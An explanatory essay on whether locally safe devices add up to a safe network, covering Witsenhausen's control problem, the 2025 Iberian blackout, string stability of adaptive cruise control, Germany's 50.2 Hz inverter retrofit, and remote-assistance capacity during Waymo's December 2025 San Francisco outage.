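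J = (1 − α)² + 25α²/(1 + 25α²)

The lowest value, 0.96, occurs at both α ≈ 0.04, where the first controller expends effort to remove nearly everything, and α ≈ 0.96, where it removes hardly anything and the second controller relies on its own noisy reading.

Witsenhausen's alternative was to have the first controller move every positive deviation to +5 and every negative one to −5, at an average cost of 0.404. The second controller then only has to distinguish +5 from −5, and noise puts a reading on the wrong side of zero about once in 3.5 million attempts. The remaining error is tiny, and the total cost is less than half that of the best linear rule.

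The first controller's correction now changes the voltage and also lets the second controller infer what the voltage is, using the fact that only two values are possible. Engineers call this signalling. The operator in an earlier example did something similar when it used an imprecise meter to count chargers, knowing that each draws either 7 kW or nothing.

More steps do better. A list of results in *A Deterministic Annealing Optimization Approach for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Control Settings* (2014) shows how the record fell:

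| First controller's rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| One step (Witsenhausen) | 0.404253 |
| Two steps | 0.190 |
| Two and a half sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| Five sloped steps | 0.16692291 |

The list gives 0.961852 for the linear rule, slightly more than the minimum of the formula above. Tseng (2019) reports in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* that an algorithm from 2017 achieved a lower cost than any previous attempt. The best known cost is thus about 0.167, and the improvements since about the 1990s have been too small to matter in practice.

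Nobody has found an exact formula for the best rule, and Lu and Li offer an explanation in a preprint of October 2026. They derive the exact boundary between cases where a linear rule is best and cases where it isn't. For σ = 5, their formula puts the boundary at k ≈ 1.98, ten times the value of k in the standard case. They prove that below the boundary, no function from a very broad family called "tame" can describe the best rule exactly. Tame functions may still come as close as anyone likes to the best rule's performance. When σ is ½ or less, the linear rule is always best, so dividing the information doesn't always cause this difficulty.

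The example gives both sides some support. One perfect reading for the second controller would eliminate the whole cost, which is a good argument for sharing data. But if sharing is impossible, a clever local rule removes more than four-fifths of the cost of the best linear rule. That result depends on the same designer choosing the rules for both controllers. If the controllers belonged to different companies and the second company didn't know about the steps, its controller would misread the signal. Devices from different owners would need to agree on the code beforehand, which is itself a way of pooling knowledge.

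### Planning for two agents who see different things

Witsenhausen's controllers each act only once. When agents act repeatedly, the number of possible plans becomes enormous. Suppose an agent takes five actions, chooses between two options each time, and receives one of two readings between actions. A plan has to specify what the agent does after every possible series of readings. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such series, which gives 2³¹, or about 2 billion, plans. Two agents have 2⁶², or nearly 5 billion billion, pairs of plans.

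With one agent, a planner can avoid checking every plan. Starting from the final step, she takes each series of readings separately, works out how likely each state of the system is, and picks the best action. With two agents, she can't treat the series separately, because the first agent's best action depends on what the second will do, which depends on readings the first hasn't seen. Changing one line of the second agent's plan may change the best choice on many lines of the first's.

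Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) how much harder planning becomes when agents have different observations. They considered planning over a limited number of steps for a system whose probabilities the planner knows. For one agent with a partial view, the problem is in a class called PSPACE, whose problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps slowly. For two agents with different observations, it is among the hardest problems in a class called NEXP, and the time any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. If sharing every reading took no time or resources, the agents could plan as one and the extra difficulty would disappear.

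The proof shows that no method can solve every such problem quickly, but this worst case may have little to do with ordinary networks, most of which are far from the hardest that could be constructed. On the charger street, the households are nearly interchangeable and affect one another only through the total load. Each charger can work out a rota from the date and its own number, which protects the cable without any search through plans. The proof also concerns the effort of finding the best plan before the system runs, not the speed of messages. It assumes a planner who already has a complete model, so it leaves out the unmodelled interactions that cause much of the trouble.

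### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Real failures are better evidence of what operators can learn in time. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators (the companies that run national high-voltage grids), set up a panel of 49 grid experts and regulators to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

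The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. The times below come from the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from Power Magazine's account.

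| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Oscillations disturb the grid. Operators in Spain and France damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 MW and so absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
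| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several other provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant disconnected. The grid lost synchronism only 22 seconds after it lost the transformer. Automatic systems then cut off customers, as they were designed to do in a shortage of generation, but cutting off customers doesn't lower a voltage that is too high.

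According to pv magazine, the companies running the local grids had no data on the actual output of generators below 1 MW, most of them rooftop solar panels. The companies also could not control most of these generators. Two makers of solar inverters later volunteered data showing that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose. In the minute or so before the cascade, the power that local grids drew from the high-voltage network rose by about 317 MW, and the panel attributed part of this increase to rooftop systems switching themselves off.

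This blind spot probably made the blackout worse but is unlikely to have decided the outcome. Rooftop panels account for only part of the 317 MW, which is about an eighth of the 2.5 GW of generation that disconnected or reduced its output. An operator who had seen this happening would still have needed a way to lower the voltage. Spain's shunt reactors could do this, but staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

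Other missing information mattered more. Operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Some conventional power stations fell short of their targets, and many plants had protective settings that disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. The owners could have checked those settings at any time in the preceding years. The danger was also hard to see from the control room. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out that a plant's protection responds to the voltage at its own relay, which may be on the other side of a transformer from where the grid operator measures it.

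The investigation is also a fair test of the claim by Pegoraro and colleagues that nobody can fully reconstruct what happened in a system of this kind. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not explain why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had no fault records. Some clocks were too inaccurate to put events in order, and the panel warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete. After eleven months and 472 pages, the panel still lacked a complete picture, but it understood the cascade well enough to make 22 recommendations.

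Several of the panel's recommendations concern data. The panel wants a permanent framework for sharing data between generators, local grid companies and national operators, so that investigators don't have to negotiate legal terms after each incident. Companies should be able to supply standard records within 24 hours of a major event. Operators should see their reserves of reactive power in real time, along with power flows and the state of small generators down to individual local lines. The panel also wants grid companies to look into every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days, when a wrong setting does little damage.

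Besides relying on data, it recommended automatic switching for the reactors, plants that adjust their reactive power to the voltage they measure, and small solar systems that stay connected through short periods of high voltage. These are the measures that would work within 22 seconds, and most need no message from a control room. The recommendations are voluntary.

### Where better measurement did work

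Half an hour before the blackout, the same operators had successfully dealt with a different problem, two oscillations that lasted five minutes and three minutes. That was long enough for people to notice them and act. Operators in Spain and France had a common protocol, and its measures damped both oscillations. This is evidence that central supervision can work when minutes are available. But the measures also raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range at the time, and this left the grid more exposed to the next problem.

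After an earlier blackout, measurements helped engineers correct an inaccurate computer model of the grid. On 10 August 1996, oscillations in the power flowing between the Pacific Northwest and California grew until the grid of western North America broke apart, cutting off about 7.5 million customers. When engineers entered the day's conditions into their standard model, it showed the oscillations dying away, although recordings from the grid showed them growing. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt described in 1999 how engineers corrected the model, including its treatment of generators and of a long direct-current line, until it reproduced the recordings. Western utilities began requiring owners to test their generators and share the results.

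In 1996, the utilities had pooled their data in one model and nobody was hiding the answer, but the model was wrong. More data of the same sort would have produced the same false reassurance. A recording of the whole system's behaviour helped because engineers could compare it with the model's prediction.

### What pooling can supply

Pooling works best for scattered facts that change slowly. A cable's limit, a plant's protective settings and a household's usual departure time stay the same for days or years, so even a slow, clumsy process can collect them before anyone needs them. In Spain, the most useful facts were probably of this kind. If nobody collects such facts, the cause is more likely to be cost, secrecy or a lack of authority than slow communication.

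A control room can use facts that change within seconds only if the whole chain from meter to switch is automatic and acts before the harm occurs. Otherwise the local device should respond, using settings the control room chose beforehand.

Pooling knowledge doesn't by itself reveal interactions that nobody has modelled correctly, as the western utilities learned, or events that nobody has imagined. It is unclear whether anybody could have imagined the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, but the panel found its causes so similar to those of a 2024 blackout in south-eastern Europe that it began by amending two recommendations from the investigation of that earlier blackout.

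Experiments could help settle some of the remaining disagreement. Investigators could rerun the simulation of 28 April twice, first with a perfect live view of rooftop solar for operators but no faster equipment, then with automatic reactors but no new data. If the first run still ended in a blackout and the second did not, defenders of local decision-making would have the better explanation of that day. Grid companies could install detailed monitoring in randomly chosen districts and compare the number of overloads and unexplained disconnections there with the number elsewhere. After every serious failure, investigators could also record whether anyone had known the missing fact beforehand and how long there had been to pass it on. A few dozen such records would show how often pooling knowledge could have helped, which both sides can now only guess.

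## Do safe devices add up to a safe network?

If every device on a street were safe regardless of what the others did, nobody would have to gather facts about the whole street. Regulators who test products one model at a time partly rely on this idea. Critics say that testing one device reveals little about a thousand running side by side. *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) gives the example of programs that edit Wikipedia automatically. Trusted editors run them, anyone can read their code, and all are meant to improve the encyclopaedia. Even so, pairs of them undid each other's edits for several years before anyone noticed.

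Yasseri also argues that unpredictability grows exponentially as a system gains members. His example does little to support this claim, because the programs worked together much better on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, and he attributes the difference to the people who ran them. Whether safe devices add up to a safe network depends on what "safe" means for each device and on how the devices are connected. A line of cars is the simplest case.

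### How a line of cars enlarges a dip in speed

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at the speed its driver has set, or at a chosen gap behind a slower car. When the car in front briefly slows down, the follower slows too, sometimes by more than the leader did. When that happens, the next car has to respond to a larger drop in speed. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if such a disturbance shrinks as it travels back through the line, and string unstable if it grows.

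Let g be the amplification factor, which is the follower's dip in speed divided by the leader's. In a line of identical cars, a dip of size d at the front becomes

d × gⁿ

at the nth follower, so the line is string stable if g is less than 1. With g = 1.1, a dip of 1 metre per second (m/s) grows to about 2.6 m/s after ten cars and 6.7 m/s after twenty. With g = 0.95, it shrinks to about 0.36 m/s after twenty. A passenger in the first follower would hardly feel the difference, since her car slows by 1.1 m/s in one case and 0.95 m/s in the other.

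The factor also depends on how quickly the leader's speed varies, so a string-stable car must not amplify variations of any frequency. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe a cruise control system with this model:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car in front − own speed)

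Here η is the gap at a standstill and T is the time gap in seconds that the car tries to keep. The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. If the sensors work without delay, the amplification of a speed variation with frequency ω is given by

g(ω)² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) ÷ ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

and g(ω) stays at or below 1 for every frequency exactly when

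k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

A car that keeps a two-second gap therefore passes if k₂ is at least 0.5. This means that for each 1 m/s by which it is catching up with the car ahead, it slows by at least an extra 0.5 m/s every second. Longer gaps and stronger reactions to the speed difference both help.

### Tests of cruise control on real cars

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and the researchers fitted their mathematical model to the recordings. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance. With the fitted values, the left side of the condition above is between 0.3 and 0.9, far below the required 2, even ignoring the sensor delays of up to a second that the researchers also found. Yet with the same values, a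 car following a leader at a steady speed settles at the right gap.

The researchers then drove seven cars of one model in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph, with each follower on its shortest following setting. The lead car slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before, until the seventh fell below 25 mph, the speed at which the cruise control switches off and the driver has to take over. The 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an average amplification factor of about 1.23 per car.

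This evidence partly supports both camps. Tests with only two cars had already revealed the fault, so a laboratory could have found it without running a longer line of cars. But the model fitted to those tests predicted that the seventh car would slow only to about 33 mph, so the laboratory would have underestimated the slowdown.

The tests do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers also enlarge disturbances and Gunter and colleagues did not compare them with the cruise control systems. They caution that the commercial systems may still do better than people. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test of a 2015 electric car whose cruise control was string unstable but could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. Newer cars may also behave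 differently.

### One hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

If ordinary cars enlarge waves in traffic, a few specially programmed ones might absorb them. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. Human drivers soon produced a stop-and-go wave without any obstacle, and a single controlled car then damped it.

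It is hard to know what this means for a motorway. If each of twenty human drivers enlarged a dip in speed by 10 per cent, the controlled car would have to cut it to less than 15 per cent of its size to stop it growing from lap to lap. With one controlled car in fifty, that car would have to cut the dip to less than 1 per cent. This calculation overstates the cut needed for large waves, which stop growing once cars have come to a standstill, but it shows why the researchers needed a test in real traffic.

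The CIRCLES consortium, led by four American universities, ran a road test on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the team sent test cars into the morning rush hour on five days, on a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic.

In *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain how the 100 cars worked. A central program, the Speed Planner, estimated conditions along the road and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Its commercial traffic data arrived about three minutes late, so it also used reports that the team's cars sent every second. A second program in each car combined the target speed with the car's sensor data and adjusted the cruise control. The three makes of car gave the team different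 data because of trade secrets and differences in design. In some of them, the program could detect whether there was a vehicle within roughly 80 metres but not how far away it was.

Some controllers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a score. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024) trace the development of these controllers from simulation to the road. Lee and colleagues describe a score that penalised hard acceleration, departures from the target speed, gaps that were too short or too long, and fuel use. The team also limited the speed setting the controllers could request to at most 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

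The team chose its controllers by their effect on traffic. It combined two versions of the Speed Planner with twelve versions of the in-car program, and simulated them in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and on a clear road. It compared the fuel economy and average speed of all the vehicles, and the number of vehicles that got through. Even so, Lee and colleagues accepted that they might not fully understand the road's behaviour until the test began, and designed the system so that they could use one day's data to choose the next day's controller.

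The reported benefit is substantial, but the evidence for its size is not strong. BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. Roadside cameras don't measure fuel use, so such a figure depends on a model that estimates it from the cars' speeds. Traffic also varies for many reasons besides the controlled cars, and five mornings are a small sample.

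*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) examines one of the 100 cars in detail. The team expected controlled cars to make up only 1 to 3 per cent of traffic, so each would have 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around it. The analysis uses the variation in vehicles' speeds along their paths, which the cameras could measure directly. This is a better test of whether the wave shrank, but it covers only one car, which used a different controller from the reinforcement-learning ones.

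### Why German solar panels had to switch off together

A German rule for solar panels became dangerous because a change in a power grid's frequency reaches every device at almost the same moment, unlike a disturbance on a motorway, which passes from one car to the next.

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and until 2011 German rules required small generators on local grids to disconnect when a surplus of power pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz. It made sense for any one generator to stop producing power during a surplus. While there were few of these generators, switching them on or off hardly affected the grid.

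Then subsidies made solar power popular. The *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) by FNN, the body that writes Germany's technical rules for grids, warned that a large disturbance could now cause much of the country's solar generation to be lost at once. It identified about 315,000 systems for conversion, with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts (GW). According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), the reserve on the connected European grid can cover a loss of up to 3 GW.

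Suppose that on a sunny day these systems are producing 6 GW and a fault elsewhere leaves the grid with a surplus of 1 GW. The frequency reaches 50.2 hertz, and every inverter disconnects, as the rule requires. The surplus becomes a shortage of 5 GW, which is 2 GW more than the reserve can cover.

The average system in the study had a capacity of about 29 kilowatts, so roughly 105,000 of them at full power would match the whole reserve. Testing a single inverter could not have shown when Germany passed that number, because each new inverter behaved exactly like the earlier ones.

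FNN proposed that about a third of the systems reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, as new systems already had to. The other two-thirds would still switch off abruptly, but at different frequencies depending on the type of inverter. If 9 GW were divided equally among ten such frequencies, each step would remove at most 0.9 GW, well within the reserve. FNN also specified when systems should reconnect, since a simultaneous return could cause another disturbance.

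The repair was slow because technicians had to visit most sites. FNN planned to convert between 8,500 and 11,000 systems a month for about three years, at a cost of €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. The estimate left out some costs to grid companies and manufacturers. FNN set aside up to €2 million more to adapt the backup generators that supply neighbourhoods during maintenance.

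The government made the work compulsory in its System Stability Ordinance. Netztransparenz's *System Stability Regulation* explains that the national grid operators had to list which inverters needed which repair, and the local grid companies had to carry out the repairs. According to BMWi, the local companies also financed the repairs, under rules in the ordinance and the renewable energy law. In August 2014, when Germany had converted 200,000 systems, pv magazine (2014) reported that the number of organisations involved had caused delays. Rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, to keep the cost down.

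Low frequency posed a similar problem. Many wind, biomass and small hydroelectric plants disconnected when the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, which would have made a shortage worse. NS Energy reported that Denmark, Italy and perhaps Belgium and France might also have to act against such risks.

DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, a case study from a certification company, concludes that engineers need to test systems as well as components. That is reasonable, but Germany solved the problem by writing a better rule for inverters, not by testing whole grids. Clean Energy Wire reports that a gradual response has been compulsory across Europe since 2018 and has helped steady the frequency in real disturbances. Someone had to study the whole grid to write that rule, but a laboratory can test a single inverter for compliance.

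### Thermostats that start heating together

A clock can synchronise devices just as well as the grid's frequency can. Many smart thermostats let a house cool overnight and warm it before the household wakes. This saves energy in each home, but the heating systems then all run hard at the same time.

Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University studied this in a 2022 paper, using data that ecobee thermostat owners had volunteered to share. Lee told S&P Global (2022) that the data showed in fine detail how people actually heat their homes. The paper, as quoted by Utility Dive, found that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40 per cent higher than in previous estimates, which had not accounted for thermostats that lower the temperature at night.

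The 40 per cent figure compares these homes with earlier estimates, so it does not measure the effect of replacing old thermostats in the same homes. People who buy a smart thermostat and donate their data may also keep unusual hours. The problem is mostly a future one, since few homes in the region have electric heat pumps, and Zhang told Utility Dive that he was not claiming it existed already. New York's grid operator expects its yearly peak demand to move from summer to winter in the mid-2030s, as more homes heat with electricity.

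Cornell's graduate housing complex adds a random delay before its heat pumps start, much as British rules do for car chargers. According to Zhang, this helps protect a small local grid from a sudden surge. The delay does much less to reduce the longer peak that follows, as with the street of car chargers. He recommends much better insulation, so that houses lose less heat overnight and their heating has less to replace.

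### The same rule and the same signal

The solar inverters and the thermostats each followed a sensible rule, but a signal that reached all of them at once caused trouble. *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022) describes a simulation in which the signal was a price. Each household's software chose the cheapest hours to heat the home. Because the prices were the same for every household, the software chose similar hours for all of them, and total demand swung sharply. The swings were much smaller when the software coordinated the households.

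Large numbers of devices can make a network steadier if they don't respond to a common signal. Suppose 10,000 air conditioners each draw 2 kilowatts and run half the time. If they switch on and off independently, they draw 10 megawatts on average, and the total typically varies from this by only about 0.1 megawatts, or 1 per cent. If they all switch together, the total swings between zero and 20 megawatts. Yasseri's claim that unpredictability grows with numbers is therefore wrong for independent devices, because their total varies less, relative to its average, as more of them join.

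A small change in target temperature can synchronise many air conditioners. *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013) analyses the case where a power company raises the target on many units at once, from 20 to 21 °C. Each unit lets the room temperature vary by 1.5 °C, so the change moves its switch-on point from 20.75 to 21.75 °C and its switch-off point from 19.25 to 20.25 °C.

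Every air conditioner running in a room below 20.25 °C switches off immediately. If the rooms were spread evenly over the old range, that is two-thirds of those running. The rest have at most half a degree of cooling left, while even the warmest room must warm by a full degree before its air conditioner starts again. Unless the rooms warm more than twice as fast as they cool, at some point no air conditioner will be running. Later they start again in bunches, and demand rises and falls until small differences between the rooms gradually spread out the starts.

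The devices don't need a supervisor to prevent this. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) presents a rule that each device can follow without communicating with the others. The paper proves that identical devices following the rule fall out of step, which shows that local rules can sometimes guarantee how a whole network behaves. Its simulations suggest that the rule also works when the devices differ, although a simulation is weaker evidence than a trial in people's homes.

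### Small gains

Control theory has more general guarantees of this kind. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, concerns systems that affect each other in a loop. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a disturbance. If two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂ feed into each other, a disturbance of size 1 returns after one trip around the loop with a size of at most γ₁γ₂, after two trips (γ₁γ₂)², and so on. If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, all these echoes together add up to no more than

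1 + γ₁γ₂ + (γ₁γ₂)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ₁γ₂)

so the disturbance cannot grow without limit, whatever else is inside the two systems.

The charger street shows what the theorem requires. Suppose that once a second, each charger sets its power to 7 kW minus 0.2 kW for every volt below 236. Each kilowatt drawn from the cable lowers the voltage by 0.2 volts, and for simplicity we assume the voltage is the same at every house. With N chargers, the gain around the loop is N × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04N.

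For twenty chargers this is 0.8. If the voltage is 1 volt too low, it is 0.8 volts too high a second later, then 0.64 volts too low, and it soon settles. The chargers end up drawing 78 kW together, below the cable's 100 kW limit.

If ten more households buy the same charger, the gain rises to 1.2. The thirty chargers have an equilibrium at about 95 kW, which the cable can carry, but they never settle there because an error of 1 volt grows to 1.2 volts in the next second and 1.44 in the one after. All thirty passed the same laboratory test. That test guarantees stability for up to 24 of them on this cable, and the testers cannot know how many will share it.

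A network may also fail the theorem's condition and still be stable. If each of the thirty chargers moved only halfway to its new power every second, an error would shrink to a tenth of its size each time. A regulator who insisted on small gains would reject this stable arrangement.

### Passive devices

Another guarantee, based on passivity, holds for any number of devices. A device is passive if it never gives out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has taken in since. Ordinary resistors and springs are passive. In symbols, a device with input u, output y and stored energy S is passive if S never rises faster than u × y.

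Now connect two passive devices so that the output of each becomes the input of the other, with the sign reversed in one direction:

u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁

The total stored energy can rise no faster than u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0, so it cannot rise. The network therefore has no source of energy for an oscillation that keeps growing. The same argument holds for a thousand devices, provided that the connections between them add no energy.

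Many modern devices do not meet this condition. A resistance heater that draws 7 kW at 230 volts takes 30.4 amps, but only 28.6 amps at 216 volts. A charger whose electronics hold its power at 7 kW takes 32.4 amps at 216 volts. When the voltage drops, the charger draws more current, which lowers the voltage further. It is therefore not passive for small changes in voltage, even though it may work very well as a charger.

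Delays can also break the guarantee. The two terms in the sum above cancel only if each output reaches the other device immediately. If an output arrives half a second late, the connection can act as a source of energy. Delay matters little over a few metres of cable but a great deal for devices that coordinate over the internet.

A stable network can still be unsafe. Twenty 7 kW heaters are each passive, but together they draw 140 kW and overload the street's cable, just as twenty chargers do. The overload can persist in a stable network because it is a steady state, and stability only means that disturbances die away. Preventing it requires a limit on the total load, which no certificate for a single heater can provide.

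### When a certificate is enough

A laboratory can therefore certify properties that carry over from the part to the whole, but each depends on facts about the network:

| What the laboratory checks | What has to be true of the network | What can undo the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A car never enlarges a dip in the speed of the car in front | Certified cars follow one another in a single line | Other drivers cut in or brake too hard |
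| A device reacts to a shared signal with less than a set gain | No more than a known number of devices share the connection | More devices join |
| A device is passive | The connections add neither energy nor significant delay | Messages between devices arrive late |

Certifying the parts is enough when these conditions hold, somebody keeps checking them, and the total load cannot exceed what the network can carry. A single appliance on its own circuit usually meets the conditions already, as do small numbers of devices that don't share a signal. Carmakers could meet the first condition in the table for a line of their own cars, and testing two cars on a track would identify most cars that fail it. String stability is therefore a good candidate for a product rule, although the rule would not control how people drive.

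Certificates are much less reliable when the number of devices is growing quickly or when a software update can make them all follow a new signal. Testing the network as a whole is then necessary, but such tests are limited. The CIRCLES team could examine only the traffic on one road in one week, and nobody can raise a continent's grid frequency to 50.2 hertz to test how its solar panels respond.

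In such cases a regulator can limit the total capacity that a certificate covers. Germany could have allowed inverters to switch off at 50.2 hertz only until the affected systems reached some fraction of the 3 GW reserve, say 1 GW, and required a gradual response from every system sold after that. The change would have applied to equipment not yet installed, so technicians would have had far fewer inverters to retrofit.

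## Can people intervene when many devices need help at once?

Tests and limits never cover every situation, so designers often program a device to stop and request human help when it is uncertain. Robotaxi companies call this remote assistance, because the helper may be thousands of miles from the car. Laws that require human oversight also depend on someone being able to step in.

A few people can look after a large fleet if each machine rarely needs help. Critics say the machines will all need help on the same day and for the same reason.

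### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise "fan-out". A common estimate, which grew out of work by Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich in the early 2000s, is

machines per supervisor = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can work for ten minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes one minute. During those ten minutes a supervisor can help ten other robots, so she can look after 11 in total (10/1 + 1). If an emergency cuts the ten minutes to two, she can look after only three (2/1 + 1). A fleet of 800 robots would then need 267 supervisors instead of 73.

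Even three may be too many, because the estimate assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If eleven robots stop at once, the last one waits ten minutes before the supervisor reaches it. She also needs time to notice each problem and work out what has happened. When Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays to a simulation of drone operators in 2008, the number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent.

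Large teams cope well with independent requests for help. Suppose 2,500 cars each need an assistant 2 per cent of the time. On average 50 assistants are busy, and a team of 70 is large enough over 99 per cent of the time. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars need help 20 per cent of the time, those cars need 160 assistants on average and the other 1,700 need 34, so the team is 124 people short. Managers who had seen only ordinary days, even for years, would have had no reason to hire the extra assistants.

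### A queue of stopped cars

When requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them, a queue forms. Suppose the cars send 100 requests a minute and the team can answer 70. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after twenty minutes 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 600/70, or nearly nine minutes. If requests now fall to 50 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another half-hour to clear.

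Stopped cars can also block one another. If a fifth of the team's answers went to cars stuck behind another robotaxi, the team would free only 56 cars a minute, and the queue would reach 880 after twenty minutes. In a fleet of 800, the queue would stop growing sooner because nearly every car would already be stopped.

### San Francisco on 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark across about a third of the city.

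Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. The assistant doesn't drive the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action, and the car then usually proceeds.

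Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, working in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. A Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars that December, so each assistant covered about 36. The assistants can keep up if the average car needs help for less than one minute in every 36.

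At about five in the afternoon, requests rose far above their usual level and a backlog formed. Cars sat with their hazard lights flashing at junctions and in traffic lanes while they waited for answers.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the newspaper that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie texted Mawakana that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently did not learn this straight away. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had reported were clear, and apologised that her teams had not told him sooner.

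City staff without the chief executive's number had a harder time reaching Waymo. The emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says a Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Other Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its hotline responses.

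### Counting the stopped cars

Published figures for the stoppage look contradictory, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1,593 | Stops in the affected area, each lasting at least two minutes | Waymo's data, submitted to the state regulator |
| 829 | Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo's filing to the same regulator |
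| At least 63 | Cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand | SFCTA's summary of a city hearing |

Waymo (2026) reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the area. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stops and the company's explanation that some cars stopped more than once. If every car in the area had stopped, the average would have been about two stops each. SFCTA writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", which is more than were in the area, so it has probably counted stops as cars. CBS News describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, but SFCTA describes them as cars that somebody had to retrieve, which fits better with the much larger number of stops.

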